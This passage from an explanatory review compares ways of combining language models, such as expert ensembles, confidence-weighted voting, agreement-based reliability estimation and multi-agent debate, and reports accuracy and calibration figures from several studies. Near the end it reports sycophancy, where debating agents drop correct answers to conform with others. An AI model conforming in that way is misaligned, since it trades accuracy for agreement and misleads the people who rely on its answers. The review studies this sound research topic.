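- The mathematics expert sees worked solutions to word problems.
- The commonsense expert first generates ten facts related to the question and then answers with these in its prompt.

All four experts answer every question, and a small random forest classifier, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then scores each answer. Its inputs include which expert gave the answer, the form of the question, the expert's confidence, and how many of the other experts agree. Si and colleagues trained it on 1,200 questions with known answers and tested it on 400 questions from each of twelve datasets.

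| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.6% |
| Best single expert (commonsense) | 49.6% |
| Answer with the highest confidence | 49.7% |
| Codex itself picks the answer | 51.4% |
| Trained classifier | 57.6% |
| Oracle accuracy | 69.9% |

Choosing the most confident answer was no better than always using the commonsense expert, even though all four sets of scores came from one model. This may be because a prompt with ten Wikipedia passages and a prompt with worked solutions shift the token probabilities differently, so the same score means different things. The majority vote did even worse. It counted only identical strings as the same answer, which penalised experts that answered in full sentences, and on most questions three of the four experts were working outside their speciality.

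Agreement was more informative than confidence when the system could decline to answer. Si and colleagues measured the share of questions it could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80%. That share was 32.4% using Codex's own confidence, 26.6% using the classifier without information about agreement, and 45.9% using the classifier with it.

They then tested whether the same information helps people. Twenty annotators each judged whether the system's answers to 20 questions were right. Half saw only the question and the final answer, and the other half also saw each expert's answer and the classifier's scores. The extra information raised the share of correct judgments from 57.0% to 67.5%, and the annotators worked slightly faster.

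Most of the improvement came from annotators accepting more of the right answers, 89.4% instead of 75.0%. They rejected only 43.8% of the wrong answers, up from 36.8%, and became more confident in both their correct and mistaken judgments. On a question about which of two documentaries was filmed first, three experts gave the wrong film and the multi-hop expert gave the right one. The annotator sided with the majority, reasoning that the multi-hop expert should not be expected to get simple questions right, although comparing two dates requires multi-hop reasoning. With ten people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

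The classifier scored 8 points higher than the best expert but used four times as much computation. Si and colleagues did not report what the best expert would have scored by voting over four of its own samples.

### Letting one model's confidence decide

Asking a second model only when the first is unsure takes much less computation. *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie, 2025) describes such a system, which was entered in a fact-checking competition. The task was to label claims containing numbers or dates as true, false or conflicting, given a set of retrieved documents. GPT-4 labelled each claim and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. If the rating was 5, the system kept GPT-4's label. Otherwise it used the label from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on the competition's training data with a low-rank adapter.

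A preliminary test on 100 claims with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, had been encouraging. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 0.41 over all the claims and 0.52 over those it had rated 5.

In the competition, where the entry came seventh, GPT-4 rated its confidence 5 on about 96% of the 3,510 claims, so Llama 2 was rarely used. Llama 2's labels replaced GPT-4's on 108 claims, and on another 33 it failed to produce a label. Accuracy rose from 65.6% for GPT-4 alone to 66.0%, a difference of 16 claims. The F1 score, averaged over the three labels, fell slightly, from 0.504 to 0.495.

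The published figures also allow a rough check of the ratings. Llama 2 was right on 52 of the 108 claims, so GPT-4 must have been right on about 36, or a third. On the rest, GPT-4 was right about two thirds of the time. The ratings therefore picked out a small group of claims on which GPT-4 did badly. But the prompt defined a rating of 5 as being 100% sure, and about a third of the answers with that rating were wrong, errors that no rule relying on these ratings could have found.

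This comparison nearly matches compute, since the second model ran on so few claims, but it may have left out the best single model. The fine-tuned Llama 2 alone had an accuracy of 68.5% and an F1 score of 0.594 on 1,301 claims held back from the training data. These figures are not directly comparable because the claims were different, and Duesterwald and colleagues did not run Llama 2 alone on the full competition set.

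### Estimating reliability from agreement

The selection rules described so far use either labelled examples or a model's own confidence. Rozza and colleagues tested whether the pattern of agreement among models is enough to determine which ones to trust. They compare their method to a jury judging the credibility of witnesses from their testimony alone.

The experiments used nine open models with at most 3 billion parameters, including one specialised in mathematics and one in code. The 1,560 questions comprised 1,440 multiple-choice questions and 120 school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Alone, the models scored between 24.4% and 75.0%. The lowest score is about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

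The method estimates the models' reliability with a procedure called expectation maximisation, which never sees a correct answer:

1. Assume that each model is right 60% of the time.
2. Use these reliabilities to calculate, for each question, how likely each proposed answer is to be right.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

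Suppose two models answer D, a third answers A, and each has a reliability of 60%. D is then 60% likely to be right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, against 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for A). The two models that chose D each get a credit of 0.6 for this question, and the third gets 0.4. Over hundreds of questions, a model that often chooses the likelier answer gets a higher reliability, so its answers count for more in the next pass. The final reliabilities are converted to log-odds and used as weights.

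This works if good models tend to meet at the right answer while bad ones scatter. Rozza and colleagues tested it on ten random splits of the questions, estimating the weights on one half and measuring accuracy on the other. They also varied how much of each model's output the rule could use:

| Information from each model | Equal weights | Weights from labelled questions | Weights from agreement |
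|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most common of eight samples | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Shares of all eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The top left cell shows the result of a plain majority vote. Keeping the full distribution of each model's answers, instead of only its most common answer, adds 8.4 points. Taking eight samples but keeping only the most common answer barely improves an equally weighted vote (middle row), so this gain does not come from the extra samples. Weighting the models by reliability adds another 5.5 points.

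The weights inferred from agreement did 0.6 points better than weights based on labelled questions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rozza and colleagues allowed for the variation from refitting the weights on new data.

Most of the improvement came from questions that a plain majority vote usually gets wrong. On a third of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was not the clear favourite. The majority vote got 6.2% of these right, through lucky ties, and the jury method got 55.5%. But the jury method gave wrong answers to about 4% of the questions that the vote got right.

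The two gains add up to 13.9 points, but they are measured against a vote that scored 12 points below the best single model. Most of the improvement from the better rule came from undoing the harm of giving nine equally weighted votes to models of such unequal quality. The full method scored only 2.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6) than the best model alone, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

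Even this lead came mainly from GSM8K, where the method was 20 points ahead of the best overall model. It was 2.2 points ahead on MMLU and level on the other 1,200 questions. The Qwen model is weak at GSM8K. It scored 57.5%, while a model from another family with half as many parameters scored 74.2%.

#### How the combined confidence went wrong

The method also calculates how likely its chosen answer is to be right. This confidence averaged 99.1%, while accuracy was 76.9%. The expected calibration error was 22 points.

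The calculation wrongly treats the nine models as independent and each model's eight samples as separate pieces of evidence. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was no smaller for models from different families than for models with a common origin, so picking models from several developers would not have removed it. The version of the method with a shared "lure" was about half a point less accurate.

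Counting each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence lowered the average confidence to 91.7%, with almost the same accuracy. However, this setting made the method unstable in small groups. For 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models, the procedure estimated that all three were usually wrong, so it voted against their answers and got only 15.8% right on average. The original setting produced less trustworthy confidence, but none of the groups tested with it failed in this way.

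This failure is a risk of working without labels, because a pattern of agreement can be consistent with the models being good or with all of them being bad. In the version with one answer per model, the false explanation fit the data better by the procedure's own measure, and the procedure arrived at it every time it started from a reliability of 30% instead of 60%. Rozza and colleagues suggest checking how often the result matches the most common answer. The two matched 17% of the time in the failed groups, compared with 67% in the others.

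### More models or more samples

A user could run the best model several times instead of running all nine. Rozza and colleagues sampled the Qwen model eight times on each GSM8K question and took the majority answer. This raised its overall score to 75.3% and reduced the group's lead to 1.6 points, with a confidence interval whose lower bound is zero. Extra samples could not help on the multiple-choice questions, for the same reason as with the adapters.

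This comparison matches the number of samples per model but not the total computation. The group activated an average of 22.2 billion parameters per question, more than seven times the size of the Qwen model. A fair comparison would be with a single model of about that size, which the experiment did not include. All nine models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The method did better with larger groups. Averaged over all possible groups of three models, it was 0.7 points worse than the group's best member, but it was 1.3 points better with five models and 1.8 points better with seven. A mixed group therefore needed enough members for their agreement to be informative.

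Confidence can also help to choose among samples from a single model. In confidence-weighted self-consistency, each sample's vote is weighted by its confidence score. If six of ten samples answer A with 40% confidence and four answer D with 80%, A's total is 2.4 and D's is 3.2, so D wins. This avoids comparing scores between models, but the scores must differ between right and wrong samples for the same question. A score that only reflects how hard a question is can have a high AUROC over a whole benchmark and still be useless here, because all ten samples would get about the same weight and the result would be the same as an unweighted vote.

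### Sending each question to one specialist

If a group helps because its members have different strengths, knowing which member to ask may be enough. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, tested this with three prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google. The prompts asked it to answer MMLU questions as an expert in medicine, physics or computer science, and to give a probability for each option. They then trained a system to weight the three experts based on the text of each question.

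It scored 66.5%, the same as a weighted average that used the same weights for every question. Using only the expert whose subject matched the question scored 67.2%. Results varied by several points between the three trials, so the differences among these three methods mean little, but the results don't show that adjusting the weights to the question made the answers more accurate. A related method from the same experiment had the best calibration but lower accuracy, at 64.8%. The experiment did not test the model without an expert prompt, or with one prompt sampled three times.

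The other two experiments with specialists include a similar comparison:

| Experiment | Best single member | Best member for each known type of question | Combining all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 49.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| Tenali and colleagues | 62.1% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Rozza and colleagues | 75.0% | 76.3% | 76.9% |

In all three experiments, asking one well-chosen member did about as well as asking everyone, with much less computation. The results in the middle column depend on knowing the type of question in advance, which is easy on a benchmark and harder with real users. When Si and colleagues trained a classifier to pick an expert from the question alone, it scored only 50.2%. Collecting all the answers may therefore be useful partly because they help identify which expert suits the question.

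### Combining the confidence of two models

A system that combines models also needs a confidence score for its final answer, so that it can refer doubtful cases to a person. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied how to calculate this score from the scores of two models. They tested 30 pairs drawn from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that included exams, hate speech detection and judging an author's stance. Each model answered alone, read the other's reasoning once and answered again, so each pair gave four scored answers per question.

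The researchers first calibrated each model's scores on a small set of labelled questions. This makes scores from different models more comparable, but it does not fully solve the problem of choosing between them. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models each have 80% confidence in every answer and are each right 80% of the time. The choice between them matters only on questions where they disagree. At most one can be right on each of those questions, so their average accuracy there is 50% or less, even though both still have 80% confidence. In the experiments, a weighted vote was a strong method when it included all four answers, but not when it included only the two models' initial answers.

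Their main method has two steps. First, a model's second answer replaces its first only if the exchange raised the model's confidence by more than a threshold, which they set using labelled questions. Second, if the two remaining answers agree, the method adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other answer's log-odds from that answer's log-odds.

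Two models that agree at 80% each thus produce a combined confidence of 94%. That would be correct if their evidence were independent, but the models have read each other's reasoning and may share the same mistakes. If the second model only repeats the first, the confidence should stay at 80%. Elahi and colleagues found that the combined scores were too high, and corrected them by multiplying the total log-odds by a factor between 0 and 1, again chosen on labelled questions. A factor of 0.5 turns the 94% back into 80%. Since every question gets the same factor, the correction improves calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence. The jury method's 99.1% is a more extreme case of the same double counting.

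Across the 30 pairs, the combined score was consistently better than a single model's at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 0.154 for the better model alone, 0.174 after an ordinary debate and 0.132 for the two-step method. These figures use confidence scores from token probabilities.

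The methods mostly helped identify which answers to trust. Elahi and colleagues claim only that their methods remain competitive on correctness. The ordinary debate used the same two rounds of answers, so its compute was close to that of the combined system. The single model used less, because it gave only one answer per question, combined from three samples, while the combined system needed four such answers.

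## Experiments comparing debate with a plain vote

In any multi-agent debate, the software could take a plain vote on the agents' first answers and skip the discussion. If researchers report only the accuracy of one agent and the accuracy after the debate, the vote alone might explain the whole gain. To find out what the discussion adds, they have to compare the debate with a vote on the first answers and with a vote that uses as much compute as the debate.

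These comparisons let researchers isolate the effect of the exchange between models, but only for the models, prompts and questions tested. Debate can be run in many ways, and a different prompt or mix of models may change the result, so one experiment cannot show whether debate works in general.

### The first results

Du and colleagues ran debates among three copies of a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. In their run of the cube question, the copies first answered A, C and D, so a vote would have ended in a tie. After one exchange, all three chose D.

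The results below come from 100 questions each. The arithmetic questions were expressions with six numbers.

| | One agent | One agent that reviews its own answer | Vote of three | Debate of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |

Debate beat the vote on arithmetic, GSM8K and choosing chess moves. The lead was almost 13 points in arithmetic, but on GSM8K it was four questions out of 100, which could be chance. The comparison did not control for compute, since the debate produced at least twice as many responses as the vote.

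Du and colleagues left out the vote on MMLU because they considered the individual responses hard to compare. The biographies they also tested are hard to compare, but MMLU answers are single letters that software can easily count. Some or all of the 7-point gain on MMLU may come from having three answers instead of one.

Debate can reach the right answer even when every agent starts out wrong, which a vote on their initial answers cannot do. In a small trial with 20 GSM8K problems, ChatGPT debated with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard alone solved 11 problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the debate solved 17. One problem concerned a 200-gigabyte download at 2 gigabytes per minute. After 40% of the download, the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT answered 120 because it counted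 only the missing part of the file after the restart, and Bard answered 100. But Bard's solution also included the fact that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. After reading it, ChatGPT corrected its answer to 160.

Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were quick to agree with one another. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates ended with every agent affirming the same wrong answer.

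### Three different models and a weighted vote

Copies of one model tend to share the same misconceptions. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, therefore ran discussions among ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a stated confidence. The software groups the explanations by answer and shows them to all three models with the confidence scores. Each model then answers again. The discussion ends when all three agree or after three rounds. If they still disagree, a vote weighted by adjusted confidence decides the final answer.

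The prompts also contain what Chen and colleagues call convincing samples. For each model, they looked for four questions that it first answered wrong and then answered correctly when given a human explanation. They put these examples in the other two models' prompts to show what kind of argument changes that model's answer.

On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy developed as follows:

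| | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 71.0% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| After one round | 71.3% | 77.7% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| After two rounds | 76.7% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| After three rounds | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 78.7% |

The first row shows the effects of voting and discussion separately. Voting raised accuracy by less than a point over Claude 2 alone, and two rounds of discussion added almost five more. All three models improved individually, so the gain from discussion did not come from better weighting.

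The system's accuracy depended on the human explanations. Without these convincing samples, it scored 74.5%, about the same as the vote before any discussion. Removing the confidence scores and taking a plain majority vote lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT, accuracy fell to 72.2%. They attribute this to the loss of diversity, but the change also removed Claude 2, the strongest of the three.

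The system scored 86.7% on questions about dates, compared with 78.7% for Claude 2 alone and 75.3% for a debate among three copies of Claude 2. No human explanations were available for these questions, so the result is better evidence that models can learn from one another without that help.

Chen and colleagues compared their system with self-consistency at the same average number of model calls, but they drew the self-consistency samples only from ChatGPT. Claude 2 was more accurate than ChatGPT on all five main question sets, by up to 16 points, so a vote over several Claude 2 samples would have been a harder test.

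### Five agents on seven question sets

Choi and colleagues, whose martingale proof predicts no average gain from debate, also compared debate with a plain vote, which most earlier papers had not done. They gave five copies of a small open model the same questions and recorded the majority answer before and after debate. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, using the version of debate that did best on average. Each copy read all the others' answers and revised its own twice.

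| Question set | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF (which of two replies is better) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
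| **Average** | **72.1%** | **73.8%** | **76.9%** |

The vote scored 3 points higher than debate on average, although it used 5 responses per question and debate used 15. But the whole lead comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five datasets, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Choi and colleagues give no margins of error, and a difference of about one point may well be due to chance.

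How debate compares with voting probably depends on the type of answer. In arithmetic, agents that make mistakes can give almost any number, so their wrong answers tend to differ and a few correct agents win the vote. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so several agents can choose the same plausible one. Voting helps less in that case, which gives debate a better chance of matching it.

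The vote did better on average with the other model tested, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 72.4% against 69.9% for the best version of debate. The vote also led on medicine and commonsense questions, where debate had led with Qwen. Debate led on HH-RLHF with both models.

#### An upper bound on what debate could add

Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which the software locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so that the other agents could not persuade it to change. This version can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance. The best locked version averaged 83.6%, compared with 71.6% for the same debate without locking and 76.9% for the vote, so debate loses considerable accuracy when agents abandon correct answers.

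The bound is generous, however, because locking keeps correct answers reached by luck as well as by good judgment. An agent that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. If it guesses again in each of five revisions and keeps the right answer once it finds it, it ends up right 82% of the time. Part of the 83.6% may come from repeated guessing.

Two practical versions used the majority answer as a substitute for the right one. In the first, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority. In the second, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised debate's average accuracy to about 76%, but they did so by making debate behave more like a vote, and neither was more accurate than a plain vote.

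### Debate against a well-prompted single model

In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, first titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They limited each debate to about six model calls. Their simplest baseline was a single answer from a model told to think step by step. No debate method was significantly better than this baseline in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

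With GPT-4o mini, debate clearly improves on a single direct answer but does worse than one step-by-step answer or self-consistency, so its apparent benefit depends on the baseline. Averaged over the seven benchmarks that do not involve programming, accuracy is 74.0% for a single direct answer, 77.7% for the debate method of Du and colleagues, 79.0% for one step-by-step answer, and 80.4% for self-consistency.

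The comparison puts that debate method at a disadvantage because its prompt did not tell the agents to think step by step. On MMLU, this instruction alone raised a single agent's accuracy from 65.3% to 80.7%, so the debate's 74.7% is partly due to the missing instruction. Zhang and colleagues report that adding it improved debate too. But three of the five methods already asked for step-by-step reasoning, and they did no better against the baseline.

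Debate had some successes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same debate method scored 75.4% with GPT-4o mini, against 74.0% for self-consistency. Another method scored far above the single model on one programming benchmark, but its agents could run their code and see the results, which helps even without debate.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled, compared with a single direct answer. Some methods did a lot of both, while others did little of either. Making agents more likely to change their answers will usually increase both counts, so it helps only if the agents can identify which changes are improvements.

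### A second look without the others

A debating agent gets the other agents' arguments, but it also gets a second chance at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two. They used teams of ten copies of one small model, which answered each question and then revised twice under one of three conditions:

- In debate, each agent saw its own previous answer and the answers and reasons of the other nine.
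- In isolated self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own answer.
- In the noise condition, each agent saw reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated questions.

In all three, a vote over the last ten answers determined the final answer. One question set was GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with larger, less familiar ones. The other was 100 hard MMLU questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

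On GSM-Hard, ten Qwen2.5-7B agents did better when they revised their answers, but reading each other's arguments added nothing to the gain. In the first round, at least one agent had the right answer to only 39.7% of the questions, so no vote over the first answers could have done better than that. After the debate, the vote was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for agents who revised alone and 63.2% for agents who read about unrelated questions.

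With Qwen on the MMLU questions, debate scored 60.7%, self-correction 66.7% and noise 65.0%. Self-correction also scored higher than debate with the other two models, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the gap for Llama was small enough to be due to chance.

Much of self-correction's 6-point lead over debate on MMLU comes from one bad debate run. In three runs, debate scored 63%, 65% and 54%, while self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, the setting for how much randomness goes into each answer, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, with no significant difference. They found no reliable benefit from reading other agents' answers at either temperature.

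#### What was lost and what was recovered

On the same MMLU questions, Qwen agents that held a right answer abandoned it 12.9% of the time after reading the others' answers, while agents that held a wrong answer corrected it 18.9% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the exchange helps individual agents, but the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If 60 of 100 agents start with the right answer, about 8 of them would abandon it and about 8 of the other 40 would correct theirs, so accuracy would stay near 60%.

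For Llama, the rates were 21.4% lost and 15.8% recovered. Ministral on GSM-Hard was the worst case, with 70.0% lost and 10.7% recovered. Its debates ended at 20.7% accuracy, below the 24.7% of a single agent that answered once. Self-correction raised the single agent's accuracy to 48.3%.

Loss and recovery rates describe the agents one by one. The published results for Qwen also show what happened when the agents voted:

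| | Average agent | Vote of ten | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, debate | 56.1% | 58.8% | 2.7 points |
| GSM-Hard, self-correction | 54.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 points |
| GSM-Hard, noise | 55.1% | 63.2% | 8.1 points |
| Hard MMLU, debate | 59.9% | 60.7% | 0.8 points |
| Hard MMLU, self-correction | 62.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Hard MMLU, noise | 61.7% | 65.0% | 3.3 points |

On GSM-Hard, the average agent did slightly better after debate than after revising alone, but the team did worse. This is probably because debate made the agents less independent, as the theory predicts. The loss of independence was larger here than in the idealised example with five agents.

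#### What the exchange cost

The ten agents generated roughly the same amount of text under debate and self-correction, so the Qwen comparison nearly matches compute if only output is counted. The prompts were longer under debate because they included other agents' answers. These answers made up nearly all of the extra tokens on GSM-Hard, where debate used 18,240 tokens per question and self-correction used 5,396.

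A single agent was sometimes the best choice. In their standard prompt, Bertalanič and Fortuna asked for at most four lines of reasoning. When they instead told one Qwen agent to work carefully and check its result, it scored 66.7% on the MMLU questions with about 600 tokens, matching ten self-correcting agents. But on GSM-Hard the same agent scored only 43.5%, well below either team. The team results on MMLU therefore partly reflect the four-line limit, and a debate among agents with more space might have produced a different result.

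### How agents abandon right answers

A transcript in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how readily agents can change their minds. Three agents answer a question about the feeling of someone having fun. Agents 1 and 3 choose "pleasure" and agent 2 chooses "laughter". After reading one another's responses, agent 2 switches to "pleasure" because the others chose it, and agents 1 and 3 switch to "laughter" because agent 2 chose it. Agent 3 notes that one agent has chosen laughter and writes, "I will align with that insight".

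The agents in this exchange treat disagreement as a reason to change their answers, even though none of them offers a new fact or finds a mistake. With three agents the changes can go in any direction, and here they reversed the majority. In a larger group they will usually favour the majority, because most of the text in each prompt supports the majority's answer. Suppose six of ten agents share a wrong answer and four have the right one. Each of the four reads six arguments for the wrong answer and only three for its own. If one of them switches, the next round is even more lopsided. A vote before the debate would also have been wrong, but once all four have switched, even a better selection rule cannot find the right answer, because no agent still gives it.

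The experiments suggest that debate made the agents' answers more alike and left fewer right answers to choose from. With Qwen on the hard MMLU questions, an average of 90.1% of the agents agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. At least one agent was right on 74.3% of the questions after debate, compared with 87.7% after self-correction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to, which other researchers have linked to training on human approval. Their main measure of sycophancy is the share of agents whose answer matches the most common answer from the previous round. For Qwen on MMLU, this share was 85.5%. The measure overstates sycophancy because it includes agents who already held the majority answer and those who switched to it for good reasons. Qwen's agents agreed 87.2%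 of the time before reading each other's answers, so a high share would probably match the majority afterwards even without pressure to conform.

Conformity also cannot explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where agreement was lower in the debating teams (42.3%) than in the self-correcting ones (55.2%). In 100 cases, the self-correcting team found the right answer and the debating team did not. In 56 of these, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer, but the team lost that majority as agents switched to different answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna think that the long prompt full of other agents' calculations confused the model. Ministral also did much worse in the noise condition than with self-correction, which fits their explanation.

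### More rounds, more agents and other ways to decide

Evidence is mixed on whether longer debates help by giving agents more time to find flaws in an argument. Du and colleagues found that accuracy in arithmetic rose for up to four rounds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *Voting or Consensus?*, where three copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 discussed StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy drifted slightly downwards as the discussions grew longer, apart from an unexplained jump in the tenth round. With discussion fixed at three rounds, accuracy drifted slightly upwards as the number of agents rose from one to ten. The extra agents may have helped mainly by adding answers, as extra samples do in a plain vote.

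Zhang and colleagues also varied both numbers and found that changing either one usually made no difference to whether debate beat a single step-by-step answer. However, one method improved steadily on GSM8K as the number of agents rose from three to nine, and it eventually did better than the single answer.

The rule for choosing a debate's final answer can matter more than the debate's length. Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting rules, under which agents discuss for three rounds and then choose among the proposed answers, with consensus rules, under which they refine one shared answer until enough of them agree. Consensus scored 1 to 5 points higher on exam-style knowledge questions. Voting scored much higher on two tests of reading and reasoning. On one of them, which uses murder mysteries that require putting together clues from a long text, voting averaged 54.8% and consensus 28.4%.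 The two were level on StrategyQA, the third reasoning test.

Consensus debates also ended sooner, after an average of 1.4 rounds compared with 3.4 for voting debates, so the results do not show the effect of the decision rule alone. They also do not show whether the discussion helped, because every vote came after one.

One voting rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, and 59% of these debates ended without a decision.

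Kaesberg and colleagues improved their debates by keeping the agents more independent. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every agent wrote its own draft before seeing any other, and by up to 7.4% when the agents could communicate only to a limited extent while refining their answers.

### Different models instead of copies

Many researchers who still see promise in debate argue that these experiments tested its weakest form. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they can add little to one another's answers. Zhang and colleagues share this view despite their negative results. In their mixed version of debate, each response an agent gives comes from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random each time.

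With the debate method of Du and colleagues, a mix of GPT-4o mini and Llama averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for copies of GPT-4o mini and 69.9% for copies of Llama. Most of the gain from mixing came from questions that only one of the two models could solve.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the mixed debate also beats the two models' average with step-by-step prompting, which is 72.5%. But a user could choose the better model. Averaging their published results gives 77.0% for GPT-4o mini alone with a step-by-step prompt, slightly more than the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, self-consistency with GPT-4o mini averages 80.4% and the mixed debate 80.0%. The debaters were again not told to think step by step, so a better-prompted mixed debate might have come out ahead. The comparison also lacks a vote across both models, which would show whether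 the mixture needs a debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams with five agents from each model, and the results differed sharply:

| Team | Question set | Mixed debate | Mixed self-correction | Best single-model debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen and Llama | Hard MMLU | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% |
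| Llama and Ministral | Hard MMLU | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% |

In three of the four rows, adding a second model made the results worse, and the mixed team would have done better without debating. The exception is Llama and Ministral on GSM-Hard. Their debate scored 12 points higher than the same agents revising alone, and more than 20 points higher than either model debating with copies of itself. Each row comes from a single run on 100 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance alone. Two models can apparently help each other a great deal on one kind of question and make each other worse on another, and the difference in accuracy between them does not fully explain which will happen.

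### Debating only where the answers differ

Another response is to debate less often. If all the agents agree from the start, a debate has nothing to resolve, and having them read each other's answers mostly uses up tokens. Chen and colleagues' system therefore stops as soon as its three models agree. A question they agree on at once takes three model calls, while a difficult one can take nine.

Du and colleagues observed that when many copies of ChatGPT gave the same answer, it was very hard to get any of them to change it. When the copies gave different answers, they changed them quickly and usually settled on a more accurate one. This supports reserving debate for questions on which the models disagree, since skipping it on the others should change few answers. However, models also agree when they all share a misconception, so this selection leaves out the questions on which outside criticism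 would be most valuable.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested debates in which each Qwen agent saw only two of the other nine responses, chosen at random. This cut the computation needed for debate by more than half, but accuracy was almost unchanged, at 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on the MMLU questions, and still below self-correction. A filter that picked out good arguments might do better, but a system that could reliably recognise them could also use that ability to choose the final answer without a debate.

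### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or from commercial models that are now several generations old. Size alone does not seem to make debate more useful. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the best debate and 94.3% with the vote. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the same model scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-correction. An average of 96.5% of the agents in each debating team agreed by the end, and no team changed its answer in the last round. Chen and colleagues reported 83.7% on StrategyQA for a debate among three copies of GPT-4, against 75.6% for one copy, but that comparison again does not include a vote.

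How a model works may matter more than its size. Leading models in 2026 usually reason at length before they answer, and the closest test of debate between such models is a small experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. On GSM-Hard, the ten agents' vote was right 73.0% of the time before any exchange, 72.0% after debate and 73.6% after self-correction. On the hard MMLU questions, debate scored highest for once, with 90.0% against 86.0% for the plain vote and 87.0% for self-correction.

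The agents in that experiment changed their answers much less often than the others had. In the first round of revision on MMLU, 3.3% of all agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and only 0.6% switched from right to wrong. Corrections must outnumber new errors for debate to help, and this result suggests that longer reasoning makes a model harder to mislead while still letting it accept a good argument. However, debate beat the plain vote by only four questions in a single run of 100.

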